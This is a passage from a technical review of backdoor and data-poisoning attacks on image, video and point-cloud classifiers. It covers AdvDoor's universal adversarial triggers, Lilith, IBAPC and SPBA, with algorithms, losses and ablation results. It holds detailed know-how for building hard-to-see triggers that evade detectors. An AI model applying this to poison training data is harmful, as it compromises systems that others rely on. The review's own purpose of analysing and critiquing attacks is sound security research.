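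A user who cannot retrain the model can still process the input images. Miah and Bi's defence shrinks each image, then enlarges it with a network trained to restore detail. If the predicted label does not change, the defence filters out one band of spatial frequencies at a time. Its better variant reduced LIRA's success rate to 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 2.9% on Fashion-MNIST, but only to 51.5% on GTSRB. SampDetox, an older defence that adds noise to the image and then removes it, did better on GTSRB's traffic signs, reducing the success rate to 15.2%. Noise of about one brightness level is easy to disturb, so a trigger that people cannot see may also be fragile.

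Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of retraining to where the triggered images lie in the victim's feature space. Retraining on clean images corrects the victim's behaviour in regions that contain many clean images, but does little in regions that contain few. Their attack, DSA, therefore trains a generator to move triggered images into sparse regions. It also allows noise of up to four levels, about three times LIRA's bound. Against the strongest of the three defences, DSA kept a success rate of 60% to 88% on CIFAR-10, even though its attacker controls only the training data.

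Mixing triggered features with clean ones, as the Wasserstein Backdoor and its relatives do, hides them from a defence that looks for separate groups, but if this explanation is right, it also puts them where retraining works best. Wang and colleagues did not test the Wasserstein Backdoor, although they did test Adaptive-Blend, an attack built to avoid forming a separate group. The strongest defence reduced its success rate to below 7% on all four datasets. This result is consistent with the explanation, but most of the other attacks did no better, so it does not show that the lack of a separate group was the cause.

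## AdvDoor: a universal adversarial perturbation as the trigger

LIRA requires the attacker to train the victim model. *AdvDoor* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2021), an image attack, finds its trigger before the victim model is trained. The attacker takes an ordinary trained classifier, computes one faint pattern that makes the classifier misclassify many images as the target class, and uses that pattern to poison training data. The trigger is learned by optimisation but is not sample-specific, because every image receives the same pattern.

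Researchers call such a pattern a targeted universal adversarial perturbation. It is adversarial because it fools a model whose training nobody tampered with, universal because the same pattern works on most inputs, and targeted because the model misclassifies those inputs as one chosen class.

### Computing the perturbation

Let $C(x)$ be the label that a trained classifier gives to image $x$, let $t$ be the target label and let $\rho$ be the perturbation. The attacker wants to solve

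$$\max_{\rho}\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\big[C(x+\rho)=t\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \|\rho\|_p\le\xi$$

where $X$ is a set of sample images and $\xi$ limits the size of the perturbation. The norm is usually either the largest single change ($p=\infty$) or the square root of the summed squares ($p=2$). In practice, algorithms again replace this share with the classification loss $L$ and follow its gradient. Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, do this as follows:

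1. Start with $\rho=0$ and go through the images in random order, skipping any for which $C(x+\rho)=t$ already.
2. For each remaining image, compute a small step $\psi$ towards the target class. For $p=\infty$, this is $\psi=-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x+\rho,t)\big)$. For $p=2$, it is the negative gradient rescaled to length $\epsilon$.
3. If $C(x+\rho+\psi)=t$, add the step and project the result back into the allowed size: $\rho\leftarrow\mathrm{project}(\rho+\psi)$. Otherwise leave $\rho$ as it was.
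4. Repeat until every image receives the label $t$ or the number of passes reaches a preset maximum.

The projection finds the nearest perturbation within the limit. For $p=\infty$ it clips each value at $\pm\xi$, and for $p=2$ it scales the whole vector down to length $\xi$ if it is longer. Because of the test in step 3, only images within one step of the target class contribute at first. Their combined steps then bring other images within one step of it.

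AdvDoor also accumulates steps computed on single images, and can take them from an existing attack such as DeepFool, according to Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, who re-implemented it. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the image and estimates the shortest route to the decision boundary. If $f_c$ and $f_t$ are the scores for the current and target classes, and $w=\nabla f_t(x)-\nabla f_c(x)$, the step is

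$$r=\frac{f_c(x)-f_t(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

Under the linear approximation, this step raises $f_t-f_c$ by $w\cdot r=f_c(x)-f_t(x)$, which is just enough to bring the two scores level.

Hirano and Takemoto tested their perturbations on clean models. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation with 5% of the norm of an average image sent more than 80% of images to the chosen class, and perturbations above 10% sent nearly all of them. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, perturbations of 8% redirected between 59% and 92% of images, depending on the network and the target. Random vectors of the same norm redirected fewer than 1%. Success rates on new images were within about a percentage point of those on the images used to generate the perturbations, so the effect does not depend on that particular set of images. The perturbations seemed to contain outlines of objects from the target class when they were enlarged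 for viewing.

### From perturbation to backdoor

AdvDoor turns this test-time attack into a poisoning attack. The attacker first computes a perturbation $\rho^*$ on a trained model with weights $\theta_0$:

$$\rho^*=\arg\min_{\|\rho\|_p\le\xi}\ \sum_{x\in X}L\big(f_{\theta_0}(x+\rho),t\big)$$

The attacker then adds $\rho^*$ to some of the training images, changes their labels to $t$ and releases the data. A user who trains a new model on this data minimises the ordinary poisoning objective, with $G(x)=x+\rho^*$.

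At test time the attacker adds the same $\rho^*$ to any image that the victim should misclassify.

In experiments on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of around 98%, and most of their backdoored models escaped detectors that caught every model with a patch trigger. Liu and colleagues classify the attack as one-to-one, meaning it redirects images from one source class to one target class. This is an easier task than LIRA's all-to-one attack, so AdvDoor's 98% and LIRA's 100% are not directly comparable.

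The attacker needs clean images from the victim's task, a model trained on that task whose gradients they can compute, and the ability to change some training images and labels. They don't need to control the victim's training. Liu and colleagues list the attack as applying to users who train a model from scratch or fine-tune all its layers, but not to those who retrain only the top layers.

An attack published three years before AdvDoor suggests that the requirements can be looser still. In *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) built a universal trigger from targeted DeepFool steps. In their hardest setting, the attacker had neither the victim's training data nor its architecture, and computed the perturbation on a surrogate model trained on separate traffic-sign images. The perturbation changed no colour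 value by more than 10 levels out of 255. After the attacker inserted 6,000 poisoned samples, a poisoning rate of 2.8%, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on average. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less. For comparison, they also tested a fixed trigger, a regular grid of slightly brightened pixels, whose average success rate did not reach 90% in any setting.

The surrogate data came from the same dataset as the victim's. For attackers with less data, *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) computes the perturbation on CLIP, a publicly available model trained on images and captions, so the attacker does not need to train a classifier on the full dataset.

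### The 2020 video backdoor

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, used a universal adversarial trigger in a harder setting, where the attacker could not change any labels and so could poison only videos from the target class. A clean-label attack designed for images had a success rate of 78.2% on CIFAR-10 but only 1.1% on UCF-101, a dataset of short clips of 101 human actions.

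Their trigger is a 20×20-pixel patch in the bottom right corner of each 224×224 frame. The algorithm fills the patch with random values, then takes 2,000 gradient steps to make a clean model label videos from other classes as the target class. Each step is averaged over ten of these videos. The attack limits the patch's area but not how far each pixel changes, so the trigger is plainly visible. Before adding the patch, the attacker also adds faint noise to each poisoned video to hide its natural features, so that the network relies more on the patch.

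With 30 poisoned videos, about 0.3% of the dataset, the success rate on UCF-101 rose to 82.2%. Across ten target classes, it ranged from 70.2% to 91.3%. Without the extra noise, the optimised patch reached 61.1%, compared with 2.2% for a patch of random pixels and 0% for a fixed pattern, so the optimisation accounts for nearly all of the attack's success in this setting. The attacker needed the training data and the victim model's architecture.

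*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) used the same idea for images. It computed a universal perturbation on a clean model and used it in place of the usual small square in a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, as a harder test for defences.

### Why the trigger is easy to learn and hard to see

A clean classifier has no link between a fixed trigger, such as a checkerboard, and the target class, so poisoning has to create one. AdvDoor's perturbation shifts inputs in directions that already push a clean classifier towards that class. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* cites an argument that strengthening a flaw models already have is easier than implanting a new one.

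Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, sort triggers by their effect on a clean model. A positive trigger moves the input towards the target class, a negative one moves it away, and a neutral one has no effect. Most backdoor triggers are neutral. A universal perturbation computed for the target class is positive, so training images that carry it conflict less with what the victim model learns from clean data.

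This does not explain why the network would respond to such a faint perturbation in a photograph. One possible reason, proposed in *Understanding Adversarial Examples From the Mutual Influence of Images* (2020), is that universal perturbations contain the dominant features and the images behave like noise added to them.

Networks with little spare capacity are a good test of how easy a trigger is to learn. In *Invisible and Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Compressed Deep Neural Networks*, Phan, Xie and colleagues (2022) pruned a ResNet-18 by zeroing up to 99% of its weights, then fine-tuned it on clean and triggered traffic signs. They compared a universal perturbation and a random pattern as triggers, limiting both to 8 levels out of 255. The table gives success rates, with clean accuracy in brackets.

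| Weights removed | Universal perturbation | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.92% (95.12%) | 98.20% (94.25%) |
| 90% | 99.78% (95.17%) | 97.13% (94.07%) |
| 98% | 99.39% (94.58%) | 88.90% (92.47%) |
| 99% | 98.85% (93.53%) | 47.52% (90.76%) |

A network with half its weights can learn either the universal perturbation or the random pattern as a trigger. At 99% pruning, the random pattern fails on more than half of the images and lowers clean accuracy more. Phan and colleagues suggest that the universal perturbation puts images close to the decision boundary, so a small network has to move the boundary only slightly. In their CIFAR-10 tests at the same level of pruning, a visible 4×4 patch did just as well, with a success rate of 99.78% against 99.80% for the universal perturbation. Optimisation therefore made a faint trigger almost as easy to learn as a visible one, which needed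 no optimisation.

The perturbation is hard to see because it spreads small changes over the whole image. But these universal triggers change pixel values by up to 8 or 10 levels, compared with at most about 1.3 for LIRA's noise. Hirano and Takemoto could see parts of their perturbations on whitish images. Liu and colleagues collected more than 1,500 survey responses on 20 attacks, including AdvDoor, and concluded that most of the attacks make visible changes, although the papers that introduced them usually claim otherwise.

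### How much the backdoor adds

If the perturbation already fools a clean model, the attacker may have little reason to poison anything. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, calls a universal adversarial patch a "ghost" backdoor because it has a similar effect on clean models. According to the review, an attacker can choose any backdoor trigger, whereas a universal patch depends on the model, and a planted trigger usually succeeds more often. AdvDoor uses a universal perturbation as its trigger, which gives up the free choice of trigger and leaves the higher success rate as the reason to poison the model.

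The perturbation sizes make this a serious objection. Hirano and Takemoto's 5% perturbation on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 6.7 levels per colour value if spread evenly, which is smaller than the limits used by Liao's and Phan's teams. It still redirected more than 80% of images on a clean model, so a backdoor with a 98% success rate might add fewer than 20 percentage points.

That comparison probably overstates the perturbation's effect on a clean model, because Hirano and Takemoto attacked the same model they had computed the perturbation on. A poisoning attacker's victim is a different model, and adversarial perturbations are usually weaker when transferred. The proper control is to train a second model with the victim's architecture and settings on unpoisoned data, then apply the same perturbation to the same test images. The difference between the two success rates is what the poisoning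 adds. Poisoning a third model with a random pattern of equal size would show how much the adversarial direction contributes.

The main results for AdvDoor do not include the trigger's success rate on a clean model. Phan and colleagues compared against random patterns, but for their unpoisoned models they list only clean accuracy. Testing the trigger on an unpoisoned model mattered most for their attack, because they computed the perturbation on the same network they later fine-tuned. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbation can work without poisoning, but only with a very large size limit, which would make it visible.

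Huang and colleagues did run the control for a related attack. They compute a separate perturbation for each image and target label on a clean classifier, limit it to 0.05 (about 13 levels), and use the perturbed images to poison the training data for a new classifier. They report that such perturbations have a low success rate on classifiers trained without poisoning and a much higher one on poisoned classifiers. A universal perturbation cannot adapt to each image, so its success rate on clean classifiers might well be even lower.

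The video experiments give indirect evidence that the trigger does not work equally well on every model, because its success depended heavily on the poisoning. Zhao and colleagues found success rates above 60% when between 20% and 70% of the target class carried the trigger. Outside that range they found a steep fall, to almost zero when the whole class carried it. They suspect that with no clean examples of the target class left, the network learns other features and ignores those that the trigger imitates.

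However, the same paper also reports a success rate of 68.1% with 0.001% of the dataset poisoned. Since 30 videos make up 0.3%, that would be a tenth of one video, which seems to suggest that the trigger works without any poisoning. A units error is more likely, because the paper also gives the area of a 16×16 patch as 0.005% of the frame when it is 0.5%. The intended rate was probably 0.1%, or about ten videos, though this still fits poorly with the reported fall in success when less than 20% of the class is poisoned.

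Success rates also don't show how the perturbation works inside a poisoned model. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) ran ordinary adversarial attacks on backdoored image classifiers and often reached the backdoor's target class without the original trigger. Such a perturbation may activate the backdoor, or it may exploit an unrelated weakness that leads to the same label. The paper argues that distinguishing these two cases requires constraints on the model's internal features. Backdoors seem to make universal perturbations easier to find, since *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) detects backdoored models by the smaller perturbations needed to fool them.

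### Triggers that change between training and use

AdvDoor adds the same pattern in training and at test time. Researchers have recently studied whether the two have to match. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines triggers whose strength differs between the two stages, for instance in size or opacity. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) activates the backdoor with patterns that the victim has never seen.

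Lilith's attacker can only poison data and works with a surrogate model trained on separate images. The attacker first optimises one trigger, the anchor, so that triggered images form a tight cluster in the surrogate's feature space, well inside the target class. Only the anchor enters the training data. The attacker then generates variants and keeps those whose features stay near the cluster.

The reasoning behind this is geometric. Suppose that at the centre of the cluster the target class leads its nearest rival by a score of $\gamma$, and that no class score changes by more than $K$ per unit of distance. At distance $d$ from the centre, the target's score can have fallen by at most $Kd$ and a rival's can have risen by at most $Kd$. The target class therefore still wins whenever

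$$d<\frac{\gamma}{2K}$$

Feng and colleagues do not estimate $K$ for a whole network, so the inequality explains the design without guaranteeing success on a given victim.

On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned, the anchor succeeded 99.5% of the time and the unseen variants 97.1% on average. Random variants from the same restricted set of directions as the anchor's family reached 75.0%, and discarding those with unsuitable features raised this to 93.5%. Variants outside those directions scored 10.1%, about chance level for ten classes. Most of the effect came from the choice of directions, and the feature check added the rest. The comparison does not include a clean model, so ordinary adversarial effects may explain part of some variants' success. The variants are also fairly strong, with an average maximum change of about 27 levels.

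### AdvDoor and LIRA compared

AdvDoor optimises the trigger against an already trained model and keeps it fixed while the victim model trains, whereas LIRA optimises the trigger and the victim together. In principle, LIRA searches a wider range of triggers that includes universal perturbations, because its generator could learn to output the same noise for every image. At the same size limit, the best joint solution therefore has a LIRA training loss no higher than that of AdvDoor's solution, although training may not find it.

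The wider search requires control of the victim's training, and its main visible benefit is a fainter trigger. Doan and colleagues argue that attacks that fix the trigger before training succeed less often and conceal it less well. AdvDoor's 98% success rate suggests that fixing the trigger first need not lower the success rate much if an optimiser chooses it. Huang and colleagues' attack comes close to the control experiment missing from the LIRA work, since it computes a different perturbation for each image on a separate classifier and then poisons a fresh victim. They report a high success rate even though their attacker can choose any target class on demand, which is a harder task than LIRA's, but their limit on perturbation size is ten times as large.

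The two approaches also differ in whether the trigger has any effect without a backdoor. Marksman, a later attack by Doan's group, also trains a generator together with the victim. Huang and colleagues report that its triggers do not fool clean classifiers, so the attack depends entirely on the backdoor. AdvDoor's trigger can already fool a clean classifier to some extent, which makes it easier to teach to a victim that the attacker cannot control.

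At test time, AdvDoor's attacker only has to add a stored pattern to the image, whereas LIRA's attacker has to run the generator on each image. But a defender who recovers the stored pattern once can look for it in every input. Point clouds pose a more basic problem, because a universal image perturbation relies on each pixel having a fixed position, and the rows of a point cloud have no fixed order. An attacker can avoid this by optimising a set of points to add or a deformation of the space around the object, or by using a generator that processes the shape first.

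## Joint training on point clouds: spectral and deformation triggers

LIRA's generator adds a separate small number to each colour value in an image. The direct equivalent for a point cloud would add one to each of a point's three coordinates, shifting the point. Most attacks that train a trigger together with a point-cloud classifier work differently. IBAPC (2024) and SPBA (2025) alter a shape's coarse and fine components, and 3TPS (2024) bends the space around the shape. Like LIRA, all three assume that the attacker controls training.

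### Why noise on individual points fails

A learned table of 1,024 shifts, added to the table of points row by row, would fail because the rows have no fixed order. Even two copies of the same chair would become different shapes if their rows were in different orders. The triggered shapes would share only a general roughness.

A generator can avoid this problem by calculating each shift from the point's position and the rest of the shape, much as PointNet calculates features. Reordering the rows then reorders the shifts in the same way. The shifts may still be easy to see, because moving a point changes the object's outline, whereas changing a pixel by one brightness level leaves the outlines in a picture where they were. If 1,024 points evenly cover an object about 1 unit across with a surface area of 2, neighbours are roughly $\sqrt{2/1024}\approx0.044$ apart. Independent shifts of 0.02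 out of the surface would make a flat tabletop look fuzzy, and a single shift of 0.1 would leave a point far enough from the surface that an outlier filter could delete it.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who introduced SPBA in *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness*, also argue that a small, fixed pattern of local shifts transfers badly from one shape to another, because it creates outliers and distortions wherever the local geometry is different. The attacker needs a trigger that adapts to each shape and moves neighbouring points in a coordinated way.

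### The graph Fourier transform

IBAPC and SPBA use the graph Fourier transform, which rewrites a shape as a sum of patterns running from smooth to jagged. The attacker turns the point cloud into a graph by linking each point to its nearest neighbours. The adjacency matrix $A$ has $A_{ij}=1$ if points $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. The diagonal matrix $D_G$ has each point's number of links on its diagonal. The graph Laplacian is $L_G=D_G-A$.

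To see what the Laplacian measures, take one column of the table of points, such as the heights, and call it $x$. Multiplying out gives

$$x^\top L_G\,x=\sum_{\text{links }(i,j)}(x_i-x_j)^2$$

This number is small when linked points have similar heights and large when the heights jump from one neighbour to the next.

Because $L_G$ is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1. If these are the columns $u_1,\dots,u_n$ of a matrix $U$, then $L_G=U\Lambda U^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ contains the eigenvalues $\lambda_1\le\dots\le\lambda_n$. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every point, so it is a pattern over the shape. Since $u_i^\top L_G u_i=\lambda_i$, the eigenvalue measures how sharply the pattern changes between neighbours. The first eigenvalue is 0, and on a connected graph its pattern is constant. By analogy with sound, researchers call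 patterns with small eigenvalues low-frequency and those with large ones high-frequency.

The transform of a cloud $X$ and its inverse are

$$\hat X=U^\top X,\qquad X=U\hat X$$

Each row of $\hat X$ contains three coefficients, one per coordinate, which give the strength of one pattern in the shape. A spectral trigger $\tau$ is a table of numbers that the attacker adds to these coefficients before transforming back:

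$$G_\tau(X)=U\big(U^\top X+\tau\big)=X+U\tau$$

The trigger thus adds an offset, $U\tau$, to the coordinates, just as LIRA adds noise. This offset depends on the shape through $U$, so the same $\tau$ moves the points of a chair and a vase differently. In the terms used for image attacks, $\tau$ is universal and the offset is sample-specific.

This also means that the order of the points doesn't affect how each one moves. If a matrix $\Pi$ shuffles the rows of $X$, the eigenvectors become $\Pi U$, and the coefficients don't change because $(\Pi U)^\top\Pi X=U^\top X$. The movement becomes $\Pi U\tau$, so every point moves as it did in the original order.

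### An example with three points

Take three points on a line at 0, 1 and 2, with the middle one linked to both others. The Laplacian is

$$L_G=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues and eigenvectors are as follows.

| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector | Coefficient of the points 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$ | 1.732 |
| 1 | $(1,0,-1)/\sqrt2$ | −1.414 |
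| 3 | $(1,-2,1)/\sqrt6$ | 0 |

The last coefficient is 0 because the middle point lies halfway between its neighbours. Adding 0.06 to this coefficient moves the outer points by $0.06/\sqrt6\approx0.024$ and the middle point by −0.049, in the opposite direction. If the attacker changed the heights this way instead of the positions along the line, the line would kink. Adding 0.06 to the first coefficient moves all three points by $0.06/\sqrt3\approx0.035$. Centring the cloud, a common step before classification, removes this change.

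In both cases, the squares of the three movements add up to $0.06^2$. This holds for any graph, because multiplying by $U$ does not change the length of a vector. The transform therefore determines only how the movement is divided among the points and does not make the perturbation smaller.

It also does not rule out stray points. For any single cloud, every set of point shifts corresponds to some $\tau$, including a set that moves one point far away and leaves the rest alone. The attacker has to use one $\tau$ for many shapes and penalises visible changes during training, which discourages such noise. Feng and colleagues illustrate the choice of frequencies on a patch of an aeroplane's tail. Low-frequency changes visibly deformed the patch and high-frequency changes scattered its points, while mid-frequency changes kept its shape and produced fewer outliers.

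### The arbitrary sign of an eigenvector

If $u$ is an eigenvector, so is $-u$, and neither is mathematically preferred. Software returns one of the two, and which one it returns can change with the order of the rows or a slight movement of the points. This doesn't affect an ordinary round trip through the transform, because the sign appears in both $U$ and $U^\top$ and cancels. The sign remains in a spectral trigger because it appears only once, in $U\tau$.

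In the three-point example, adding 0.06 to the middle coefficient reduces the distance between the outer points from 2 to 1.915. With the equally valid eigenvector $(-1,0,1)/\sqrt2$, the same trigger increases it to 2.085. A patch of 32 points has 32 eigenvectors, each of which can have either sign, so a single trigger can take $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, forms on the same patch. When two eigenvalues are equal, even more forms are possible, because any two perpendicular combinations of their eigenvectors are also valid.

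Feng and colleagues do not mention this problem, and SPBA succeeds more than 96% of the time on every network they tested. The attack may still work because the victim does not learn the exact movement. Flipping signs leaves the total amount of movement at each frequency unchanged, so the victim could learn to recognise an unusual amount of roughness at certain frequencies. An attacker could check this by flipping the signs at random at test time and seeing whether the success rate falls, but Feng and colleagues report no such test.

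The attacker could remove part of the ambiguity with a sign convention, such as making the entry with the largest absolute value in each eigenvector positive. This would fix the sign of $(1,-2,1)/\sqrt6$ but not of $(1,0,-1)/\sqrt2$, whose two largest entries are equal in absolute value. Symmetrical shapes, which are common among man-made objects, would often produce such ties.

### IBAPC: a spectral trigger for the whole cloud

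Fan, He and colleagues (2024) introduced the first of the two spectral attacks, IBAPC, in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifier in Graph Spectral Domain*. Unlike their earlier NRBdoor, IBAPC learns its trigger by joint training. An implanting function transforms the whole cloud into spectral coefficients and applies the trigger to them. Training alternates between updating the function's parameters and the victim network's weights, which gives the attacker a backdoored network and the function that activates it.

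Fan and colleagues chose the spectral form because changing one coefficient affects both the overall structure and the individual points, which spreads the deformation across the whole shape. They support their claim that the trigger is invisible with distance measurements, human ratings, and the difference between the spectra of the clean and triggered shapes.

Feng and colleagues report that IBAPC's trigger $\tau$ is a table of 1,024 rows and three columns, or 3,072 numbers. Unlike LIRA's generator, which can compute new noise for every image, IBAPC uses the same $\tau$ for every shape, so all the variation between inputs comes from the graph.

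The two attacks may also limit visibility differently. LIRA sets a maximum change per pixel. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* (2026), which used IBAPC as a baseline, lists a "balancing parameter" of 0.5 for IBAPC. The parameter presumably weighs success against distortion, in which case IBAPC penalises larger distortions but sets no maximum.

The same paper applied IBAPC's trigger to models without a backdoor and measured a success rate of 9.20%. PointBA-I's small sphere, which is not optimised to fool a network, reached 23.66%. The clean networks in Feng and colleagues' experiments misclassify about 10% of ModelNet40 shapes even without a trigger. If the 9.20% counts every wrong answer, IBAPC's trigger has almost no effect on a clean model. AdvDoor's attacker starts from an adversarial trigger, but an attacker who uses joint training has no reason to look for one, because the victim model can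 learn to respond to whatever pattern is easiest to hide.

An extension of IBAPC handles several target classes. *STONE* points out that this version, too, needs more than the ability to poison data.

### SPBA: one small trigger repeated across patches

SPBA applies the transform to small pieces of the shape. Its trigger has only 32 rows and three columns, or 96 numbers, and the attacker adds the same 96 numbers to every piece selected. For each shape, the procedure runs as follows:

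1. Choose 32 well-spaced centre points by farthest point sampling. Each centre and its surroundings form a patch of 32 points.
2. Score each patch by how much its curvature varies, and keep the 16 patches with the highest scores.
3. Link each point in a selected patch to its 10 nearest neighbours, and compute the patch's own eigenvectors $U_j$.
4. Replace the patch $S_j$ with $S_j+U_j\tau$ and return it to the cloud.

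The score in step 2 relies on surface normals, which are arrows pointing straight out of the surface. For a point $p$ with normal $n_p$ and a set $N_p$ of 10 nearest neighbours, the curvature is

$$C(p)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{q\in N_p}\left|\left\langle\frac{q-p}{\|q-p\|},\,n_p\right\rangle\right|$$

On a flat surface, every neighbour lies at a right angle to the normal, so $C(p)=0$. The value increases as the surface bends more around $p$. The attacker calculates the standard deviation of $C$ over each point's neighbours, then averages this over the patch. A flat tabletop scores zero, and a perfect sphere ideally does too, because it bends by the same amount everywhere. The leaves of a plant score highly, as do places where a thin part joins a flat one. Earlier research had found that people notice changes less in such places, where they have no firm expectation of what the surface should look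 like.

The 16 patches contain 512 points counting repeats, but because some patches overlap, they cover an average of 452 distinct points. This is 44% of the cloud, a large share for a trigger that its designers describe as local. The formula for reassembling the cloud does not specify how to move a point that two patches move differently.

Feng and colleagues say they use the spectral form to preserve a patch's low-frequency components, which determine its general shape, while changing the finer ones. But their formula lets the trigger change all 32 components, and only the penalties in the training loss keep the low-frequency changes small. Adding 0.06 to even the lowest component visibly shifts the whole patch, by $0.06/\sqrt{32}\approx0.011$ relative to the rest of the object, and centring the cloud does not undo this.

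### The two losses and the training schedule

SPBA's victim minimises the ordinary poisoning objective, with clean shapes in one sum and triggered shapes in the other. The poisoning rate is 0.1. The trigger has a loss of its own, which runs over the whole training set $D$:

$$\min_\tau\sum_{X\in D}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(G_\tau(X)),t\big)+\mu_1\,ED(X,G_\tau(X))+\mu_2\,CD(X,G_\tau(X))+\mu_3\,HD(X,G_\tau(X))\Big]$$

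$ED$ is the Euclidean distance between each point and its moved version, $CD$ is the Chamfer distance, and $HD$ is the Hausdorff distance. The weights $\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $\mu_3$ are normally 1, 5 and 1.

This is close to the general objective in Li and colleagues' survey, which includes a penalty for visibility. The penalties do not depend on the victim's weights, so adding them to the victim's loss would not change its training. The victim and the trigger are therefore both trained to make the backdoor work, as in LIRA. However, LIRA's victim trains on a triggered copy of every image, while SPBA's trains on triggered versions of a tenth of the shapes.

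Each training step updates the victim once with the trigger frozen, then the trigger once with the victim frozen. The second update is simple because the eigenvectors depend only on the clean shape. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the points of patch $j$, the gradient with respect to the trigger is

$$\nabla_\tau=\sum_j U_j^\top g_j$$

and the attacker never has to differentiate the eigenvectors themselves.

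LIRA avoids such rapid alternation by freezing a copy of its generator for an epoch at a time, and it adds a second stage that trains only the victim. SPBA does neither, but its victims still reached an average benign accuracy of 89.17% on ModelNet40, compared with 89.73% for clean networks. This is probably because SPBA's trigger is small. It consists of 96 numbers shared by every patch of every shape, so it can change in fewer ways between updates than the noise from a generator that is a full network. The lower share of triggered data may also help. Feng and colleagues did not compare training schedules, so neither explanation has direct support.

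They set the trigger's learning rate to 0.01, ten times the victim's, which reverses the ratio in LIRA.

### What the smaller trigger saves

Injecting SPBA's trigger takes 14.74 million arithmetic operations, compared with 939.72 million for IBAPC's, hence the reported 98.43% reduction in computation. Feng and colleagues obtained both counts by profiling the attacks' official code with a batch of 64 shapes.

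The measured ratio of 63.8 is close to the theoretical value of 64. Transforming $n$ points and transforming them back requires two multiplications by an $n\times n$ matrix, or $2\times n^2\times3$ products for the three coordinates. That is about 6.3 million products for a whole cloud of 1,024 points, and about 98,000 in total for 16 patches of 32 points.

This close match suggests that the profile left out finding the eigenvectors, the step that takes the most computation. That computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of points, so one cloud of 1,024 points needs about 2,000 times as much as 16 patches of 32 points. The true reduction is therefore probably larger than the reported one.

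Changing fewer points accounts for only part of the reduction in computation. Feng and colleagues tested this with a variant, FPSP, that applies a single large spectral trigger to about 452 evenly spaced points. FPSP needed 170.06 million operations, more than 11 times as many as SPBA, though both changed about the same number of points.

The practical benefit is smaller than the percentage suggests. Feng and colleagues measured the computation needed to inject the trigger at test time, but their conclusion describes the reduction as applying to trigger optimisation. Each training step also runs the victim model forwards and backwards twice, and a smaller trigger does not reduce that computation. At test time, a modern processor can perform even IBAPC's 940 million operations in a fraction of a second.

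### SPBA's ablations

An ablation changes or removes one part of a method to see how much it contributes. The first ablation tests trigger placement. The table gives averages over four victim models on ModelNet40: PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and PointNeXt (a later refinement of PointNet++). Chamfer distances here and below are multiplied by 1,000.

| Placement | Success rate | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|
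| One large trigger on evenly spaced points (FPSP) | 96.45% | 1.39 |
| Small trigger on 16 random patches | 96.35% | 1.29 |
| Small trigger on the 16 highest-scoring patches | 97.58% | 1.08 |

Choosing patches by their curvature score reduced the Chamfer distance by about 16% compared with random patches, and raised the success rate by 1.2 percentage points. The score is meant to put changes where people overlook them, but the Chamfer distance does not measure this, because it counts a movement of 0.01 on a flat car roof the same as one among the leaves of a plant. People rated SPBA's shapes as less suspicious than those of four other attacks, but they saw only the version with the highest-scoring patches, so it is unknown how much the selection helps against a human inspector.

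Varying the number of patches had little effect on success. On PointNet++, the attack succeeded 97.38% of the time with a trigger on one patch (about 3% of the points), 97.97% with 16 patches and 97.30% with all 32. The Chamfer distance was 0.17 for one patch, 0.11 for 16 and 0.12 for 32. It was probably lower with 16 or 32 patches because the victim model had more copies of the trigger to detect, so each copy could be fainter.

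These figures also cast doubt on the main argument for a local trigger. Feng and colleagues attribute SPBA's low visibility largely to leaving smooth regions unchanged. But when the trigger is applied to all 32 patches, it changes almost every point, and the Chamfer distance is still only 0.12, far below the 0.68 they measured for IBAPC on the same network. Most of that gap must come from something else, such as the repetition of a small trigger or the choice of penalties.

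Patch size also had little effect on the success rate. When the attacker halved or doubled it and adjusted the number of patches to match, the rate stayed between 97.00% and 97.97%. Patches of 32 points gave the smallest Chamfer distance, at 0.11, against 0.13 for 16 points, 0.18 for 64 and 0.15 for 128. Across eight target classes, the success rate varied by no more than one percentage point. At a poisoning rate of 2.5%, or about 246 shapes, the attack still succeeded 96.27% of the time.

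The weight of the Euclidean penalty, $\mu_1$, had the largest effect. These results are again for PointNet++.

| $\mu_1$ | Benign accuracy | Success rate | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.72% | 99.39% | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 89.47% | 98.50% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 89.42% | 97.97% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 87.64% | 92.70% | 0.08 |

Going from 0.1 to 1 lowers attack success by about 1.4 percentage points and cuts the Chamfer distance by a factor of more than six. Going from 1 to 2 lowers success by another 5.3 points, also lowers benign accuracy, and reduces the distance much less. LIRA has no equivalent trade-off during training, because its generator can use the full permitted change without penalty and can never exceed it.

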